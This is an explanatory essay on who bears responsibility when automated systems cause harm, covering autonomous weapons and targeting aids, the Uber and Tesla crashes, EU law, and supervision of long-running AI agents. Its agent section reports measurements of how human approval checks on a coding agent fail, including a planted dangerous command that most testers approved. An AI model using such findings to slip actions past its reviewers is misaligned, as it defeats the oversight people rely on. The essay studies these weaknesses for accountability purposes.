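In the clearest cases, a court does not need the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander who sends a weapon into a town, knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, personally commits an unlawful attack, just as if he had fired artillery at random. The doctrine could also apply to his superior, because the commander is a human subordinate who has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch, in *Mind the Gap* (2015), accepts that deliberate misuse would be punishable but argues that a commander who did not foresee what the weapon would do could rarely be held legally responsible.

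Legislators could fill part of this gap by making it an offence to use an autonomous weapon without testing it properly, or to use one outside its approved conditions. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the commander did, but would not need to show that the machine had committed a crime.

### Selecting targets and recommending them

A weapon that selects its own targets raises these problems most directly. A decision-support system only recommends targets, so formally there is always a person to hold responsible.

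The two categories can be very close in practice. A switch moves the Patriot between semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so a person made the final decision. But they had only a minute to decide, relied on a symbol on a screen, and had been trained to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

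Armed forces already use decision-support systems on a large scale. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. NATO bought a version in 2025, and in May of that year the Pentagon raised the limit on its own contract to about $1.3 billion.

The war with Iran gave the clearest public evidence of its use. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to process data faster, and said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Washington Post reported that month that Maven, using Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

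Central Command said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because teams can work in parallel and officers choose many targets before a war starts. With 50 teams, for example, each would have had more than an hour per target. At this pace, it matters how long the reviewers had and what they could check, but the Pentagon has not published either.

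In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' account, if accurate, is a warning because people approved every strike but hardly any of them exercised judgment.

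The Minab school strike is harder to classify, because reliance on AI was only one of the reported causes. Software that recommends targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's mistakes, and automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to catch them. But people chose the data, cut the staff and approved the strike. There is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense if investigators can find those people and the public can learn what happened to them.

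### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. A commander might exercise this judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon, without seeing the individual targets.

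The directive also has more definite requirements. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and people who authorise or operate them must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review, and this seems to cover much of what the Patriot does.

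The flexible wording is sensible because a rule that suits a missile interceptor would not suit a drone that hunts individual soldiers. But experience with the Patriot suggests that such wording may change little. Hawley reports that air defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect, and officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

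People also still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. For this reason, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for an update to the definitions.

### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft the elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the term the United States uses, with "control", the term campaigners prefer.

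The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and governments wanted very different things. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describe their positions:

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
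| France | One document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | No formal negotiations, because existing law already covers these weapons |

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so diplomats met informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc reports.

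Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it is binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling this a significant step forward. It is a step, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the states most likely to use these weapons have not promised to accept any limit on them.

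A treaty that limited where and for how long a weapon may operate would probably help establish who is responsible, even if it did not address responsibility directly. An investigator could check whether the commander kept to those limits, which is much easier than deciding whether the commander's judgment was "appropriate".

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, has asked for binding rules since 2021. It wants governments to do three things:

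- Ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Ban autonomous weapons that target people.
- Restrict all the others, by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which they operate, and by requiring supervision by people who can intervene in time.

In August 2026 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Secretary-General repeated a joint appeal first made in 2023. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning about a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". After the Geneva conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law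 and policy blog on 3 December, argues for a specific ban on weapons that target people.

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is about control, so better technology could make it unnecessary for a particular weapon. The proposed ban on targeting people addresses the ethical problem of an algorithm deciding who dies, which Hinds told NPR is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who agrees with Hinds would reject such a machine even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, while people who care mainly about how many civilians die would want to see the error rates first, and armed forces have published very few.

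The proposals would still allow missile defence, because missiles are military targets, and defenders can supervise the system and limit the area it covers. These rules alone would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot had classified their aircraft as a missile.

### Speed, jamming and adversaries

The first military objection to strict human control is that people can be too slow. Hawley, one of the Patriot's sharpest critics, accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people could not keep up. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriots fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that there is often no time to request this when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more aircraft were hit afterwards, and luckily no more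 missiles came.

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. Engineers responded with software that keeps a drone on course for a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that the software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A rule that required a working radio link until impact would ban these drones, even though a person had chosen every target.

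The last objection is that adversaries may not accept the same limits. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Russia's conduct in Geneva gives other governments little reason to expect Russia to show restraint. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update could let a weapon that needs human approval attack without it.

These are good arguments against requiring a person to approve every shot, but they support less autonomy than they may seem to. The need for speed justifies automatic defence against incoming missiles, but not a drone that searches a city for hours, since somebody would usually have time to look at what it found. Jamming justifies software that keeps following a chosen target after the link fails, which is much less autonomy than choosing a new one. The argument about adversaries is the broadest, but it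 applies to every arms agreement, and governments have still judged some worth signing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disputed who should set such limits. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept this.

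Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he considered the most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a person, and he offered to help improve them. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might be critical for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

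Both sides had a point about responsibility. Military commanders will answer for what a weapon does, and voters can remove the government that directs them, so it is reasonable for commanders to have the final authority. But the developer knows most about how the model fails. In the case of the programmers and commanders, control was lost because the people who understood the weapon left responsibility to people who did not. A supplier that says its product is unfit for a purpose, and declines to sell it for that purpose, avoids leaving responsibility to others in this way. The Pentagon's assurance was also weaker than a contract, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can change it.

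On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defence work. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The war with Iran began the next morning, and American forces kept using Claude in Maven.

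Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. These rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier and did not change the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

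## Is it fair to hold people responsible for outcomes they could barely control?

Under Shneiderman's principle, designers should give people control, but people are responsible whether or not the designers succeed. If a machine does most of a job but the operator is still responsible for all of it, the operator may be blamed for a bad design. A company could even keep somebody at the controls mainly to take the blame. Two fatal car crashes, in Arizona and Florida, show how differently the law can treat the person at the wheel.

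### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares an operator who had limited control over an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. In early headlines, the press blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

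Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft after ice blocked its speed sensors. One pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's input. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

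Certification can have the same effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of these accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the fault, apart from patients' reports of pain.

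Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Some of the blame they received was therefore reasonable, and deciding how much requires estimating how much control they had. Investigators of the Arizona crash published enough data to make such an estimate for that case.

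### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

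| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
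| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. The software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

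Uber suppressed braking for one second because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking systems. Uber disabled them during self-driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the car could not prioritise between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

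About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video. They had still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban in less than a year, but nobody seems to have checked Vasquez's recordings.

The backup driver looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

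The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of drivers contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

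Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could not change the software, but she could have watched the road. Research on vigilance explains why a supervisor's mind wanders, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but she still chose to stream a show while on duty. Uber's managers had more control than she did, and they knew that drivers used phones. An attentive driver, Volvo's brakes or software that allowed for jaywalking would each probably have prevented the death. Blaming Vasquez therefore doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility. It was fair to hold her responsible, but less fair for prosecutors to charge only her.

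### Tesla and the driver in Florida

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

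Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom let the first two claims go to trial. She held that McGee could admit to driving unsafely without bearing all the responsibility, partly because he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

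The victims' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that Tesla should have restricted the system to the roads it was designed for. Tesla had also released a video in 2016 with a caption saying that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla's caption plainly describes a moral crumple zone. The footage later turned out to be staged.

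In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the total damages of about $129 million was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

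Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that punitive damages are wrong when a carmaker has followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and warned drivers, and someone else was mostly at fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

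The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the jury decided the case under strict liability, which requires a defective product but not a careless manufacturer. Tesla's 33 percent therefore does not measure how much moral blame the company deserves. Punitive damages do express blame, which is why they are the most disputed part of the verdict.

The verdict also does little for drivers. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If a jury again assigned Tesla a third of the fault and the driver the rest, a driver who sued would receive nothing in most American states, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame.

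### Knowledge, power and accepting a role

An old rule in philosophy, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people deserve blame only for what they do knowingly and voluntarily. Applied to an operator, it has two conditions:

- The operator knew about the danger, or could reasonably have been expected to know.
- The operator could have done something that would probably have prevented the harm.

Both conditions come in degrees, so blame should too. An operator with half a second to interpret an unfamiliar alarm deserves much less blame than one who had a minute and a clear display. An earlier choice that left someone with little control can also add to the blame. Vasquez could do almost nothing in the last second because she had looked away, whereas a pilot whose airline never taught him to recover from a stall made no such choice.

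On the rival view, people who accept a role also accept responsibility for what goes wrong in it. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens applied this view to autonomous weapons, proposing that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon did, even without any causal link to the harm. The post would carry prestige, and its holder would accept this risk in return. The US Navy already does something similar when it relieves captains of command for collisions that happened while they were asleep.

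This arrangement gives victims somebody who must answer to them and gives the person in the role a strong reason to reject unsafe equipment. But it is fair only if that person understands the risk and can refuse it. A general can probably do both, but an hourly worker who needs the job may be unable to refuse and may not know which safety features the company has disabled.

People can agree to pay for damage, explain it in public or resign, but agreeing cannot make them guilty, because guilt depends on what they did. Accepting a role can therefore justify assigned responsibility and some kinds of liability, but not imprisonment for a failure the person had no way of preventing.

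Aviation law follows the second view more closely than the first. Aerospace America (2026) reports on a talk by Amy Pritchett, the head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, about the federal rule that makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight. She said that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome." This applies even to a remote pilot, regardless of how much automation is in use.

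An army commander, like a pilot, remains responsible for delegated tasks, but a commander can train subordinates and often choose them, while a pilot has to work with whatever automation the airline bought. Pritchett objects that designers let this automation act on its own and expect the pilot to notice rare failures and take over instantly, often in situations that pilots seldom practise.

She thinks pilots are still needed. Something technical goes wrong on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually handle it without trouble. Accident statistics leave out these successes. She proposes automation that explains what it is doing, detects when it is reaching its limits and asks for help. This would make it fairer to hold pilots responsible and help to divide blame. If a system was supposed to ask for help and did not, its designers would be responsible for the failure.

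### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's consent, or authorised by law. In the first two cases, people can still contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

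Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add an employee who approves whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The agency can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision.

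The AI Act has more detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

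Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend its use if they find a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties fall on the organisation rather than on the employee who oversees the system.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

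Articles 14 and 26 come close to the rule that responsibility should match ability and authority. Their weakness is that they don't require anyone to show that overseers catch a particular share of errors. Skitka's experiments also suggest that being aware of automation bias only partly remedies it.

The new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay for death, injury, property damage and some losses of data caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software and AI. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

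The directive treats shared fault differently from the court in Florida. If a court found that a car was defective and the driver also at fault, the outcomes would compare roughly as follows:

| Who sues the carmaker | Where | What the carmaker pays |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | Florida, as in the Benavides case | Its own share, 33 percent |
| A bystander | EU | Everything, though it may be able to recover part from the driver |
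| The driver | Most American states | Nothing, if the driver was mostly at fault |
| The driver | EU | A reduced amount, possibly nothing |

A European bystander is therefore better protected against a driver who has no money. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages or cover people who lose a job or a loan because of faulty software. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

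### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument is roughly this:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
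2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they often defer to wrong advice and override correct advice.
3. The oversight therefore provides little protection, but it reassures the public and makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

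Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

One reply is that people can be useful even if they are poor at catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons to involve a person, such as treating someone with dignity, explaining a decision or slowing a process down. A benefits claimant, for example, may reasonably want to talk to a person who can listen. But the conversation does not help much if the official cannot change the result. Crootof and her co-authors also warn that the person may be there mainly to absorb liability.

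Johann Laux, of the University of Oxford, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions can take this into account, for example by making overseers give reasons, limiting their terms and having others review their work. Democracies treat officials in much the same way.

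Defenders of the AI Act can add that human oversight is only one of its safeguards, because developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records. This is a good answer to the objection that oversight replaces better rules, though in practice an organisation may still rely on its overseer.

Green's second step is too general, since the Swedish mammography trial suggests that some people can work well with automated systems. But the trial also supports his proposal, because the researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it. Few organisations that appoint an overseer have comparable evidence.

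### Dividing responsibility

Compensation is the easiest part of responsibility to separate from blame, because victims need money whoever was at fault. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car has to pay an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove which line of code or which person caused the crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides criminal responsibility too. Once its rules are in force, which the government expects in 2027, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation will be responsible for the driving. The person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and remains responsible for things like insurance. This arrangement matches responsibility to control quite well,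 but it does not cover systems like Autopilot, which require the driver to watch the road throughout.

For supervised systems, each party can answer for the decisions that it actually controlled. In Tempe, Uber was both the designer and the deploying organisation:

| Party | What it controls | What it would answer for in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Software, alerts, limits and testing | Discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, and suppressing the brakes without an alert |
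| Deploying organisation | Staffing, training, supervision and where the system runs | Removing the second employee, and rarely checking the videos |
| Operator | Their own attention and actions, in the time available | Looking at a phone instead of the road |

Safety specialists sometimes use a substitution test to decide how far to hold an operator responsible. They ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation. If so, the main fault lies in the situation, and punishing the operator will not prevent a repeat.

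The result depends on whom they imagine as the substitute. A fully attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, so by that standard the fault was mostly Vasquez's. But a realistic substitute would have been another Uber driver, alone at night on a route she had completed 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones even though it rarely checked, so some of Vasquez's colleagues might well have missed Herzberg too. This makes the decision to rely on one unsupervised person much harder to defend, though it does not excuse Vasquez.

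## Does the principle hold for AI agents that work alone for hours?

An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by using tools and taking actions itself. The person who assigns the task often knows only what the result should be, whereas Rafaela Vasquez at least knew which road her car would take. If a manager asks an agent why a payroll program underpays some employees, it may search the code, query the staff database, run tests and rewrite a formula without the manager choosing any of these steps.

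Shneiderman's demand for anticipation is hard to meet when an agent works alone for hours. The agent chooses each step based on what it has just found, so neither its user nor its developer can list the steps beforehand. Agents are also hard to monitor because they can act faster than a person can read and can pass parts of the job to other agents. Under mission command, a military captain also lets a lieutenant decide how to carry out an order, but the captain has had months to learn how the lieutenant thinks.

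### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The latest figures come from METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although most of the human times are estimates. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

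The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This makes supervision harder, since a week of human work may arrive in a day. An agent also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so someone has to check which tasks failed.

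Real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks that the companies' models managed. The gap is a good reason to distrust some forecasts, but it doesn't help the supervisor much, because an agent can do a lot in a few minutes.

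### Approval requests

The obvious way to keep a person in control is to make the agent ask before it acts. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, did this by default, showing the user each command and waiting for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about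 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at stake. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But the result fits what Mackworth and Skitka found about vigilance and automation bias. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims but accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely.

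Many users stop reviewing individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code blanket approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40 percent. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written standing rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and Anthropic considers most of these rules about as permissive as allowing any command.

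Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is short, comes before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. It also restores some of the user's ability to anticipate what the agent will do, which Shneiderman asks for, much as a flight plan does for an air traffic controller. But it cannot cover what the agent discovers while working.

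### When people interrupt

Experienced users also interrupt more. Anthropic found that people with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of its turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

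This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more correction. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These people were clearly paying some attention, but the figures do not measure how many dangerous actions they stopped or missed.

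Most turns leave little time to interrupt, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Pritchett wanted cockpit automation to ask for help in the same way. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that is confident in a wrong answer won't ask.

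There is less evidence from outside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary of other research, Sarkar found in 2025 that experienced developers were more likely than others to accept code written by an agent. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and found that the agents businesses regularly used tended to be simple and supervised.

### Checking the result

People may not need to anticipate an agent's steps if they can check what it produces, as Maes did with her car mechanic.

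The best example so far comes from mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as numbers break down into primes, and one theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines.

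That is roughly 20 lines a second, day and night. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,500 working days, or six years, to finish. So nobody could have supervised these agents by reading everything they wrote.

Nobody had to check each step themselves, because Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. It does not matter how an agent found the step or how many bad ideas it tried first. People still have to make sure that the final statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof, mean what mathematicians intend, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless.

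The check also caught a human error. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

Axiom's staff chose the theorem, gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof and put their names on the result. They lost nothing important by giving up control of the individual steps. Their approach is hard to reconcile with Shneiderman's demand for anticipation, but it satisfies the rest of his principle quite well.

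### Where checking falls short

The method worked because the project met four conditions:

- There was an exact standard for a correct result.
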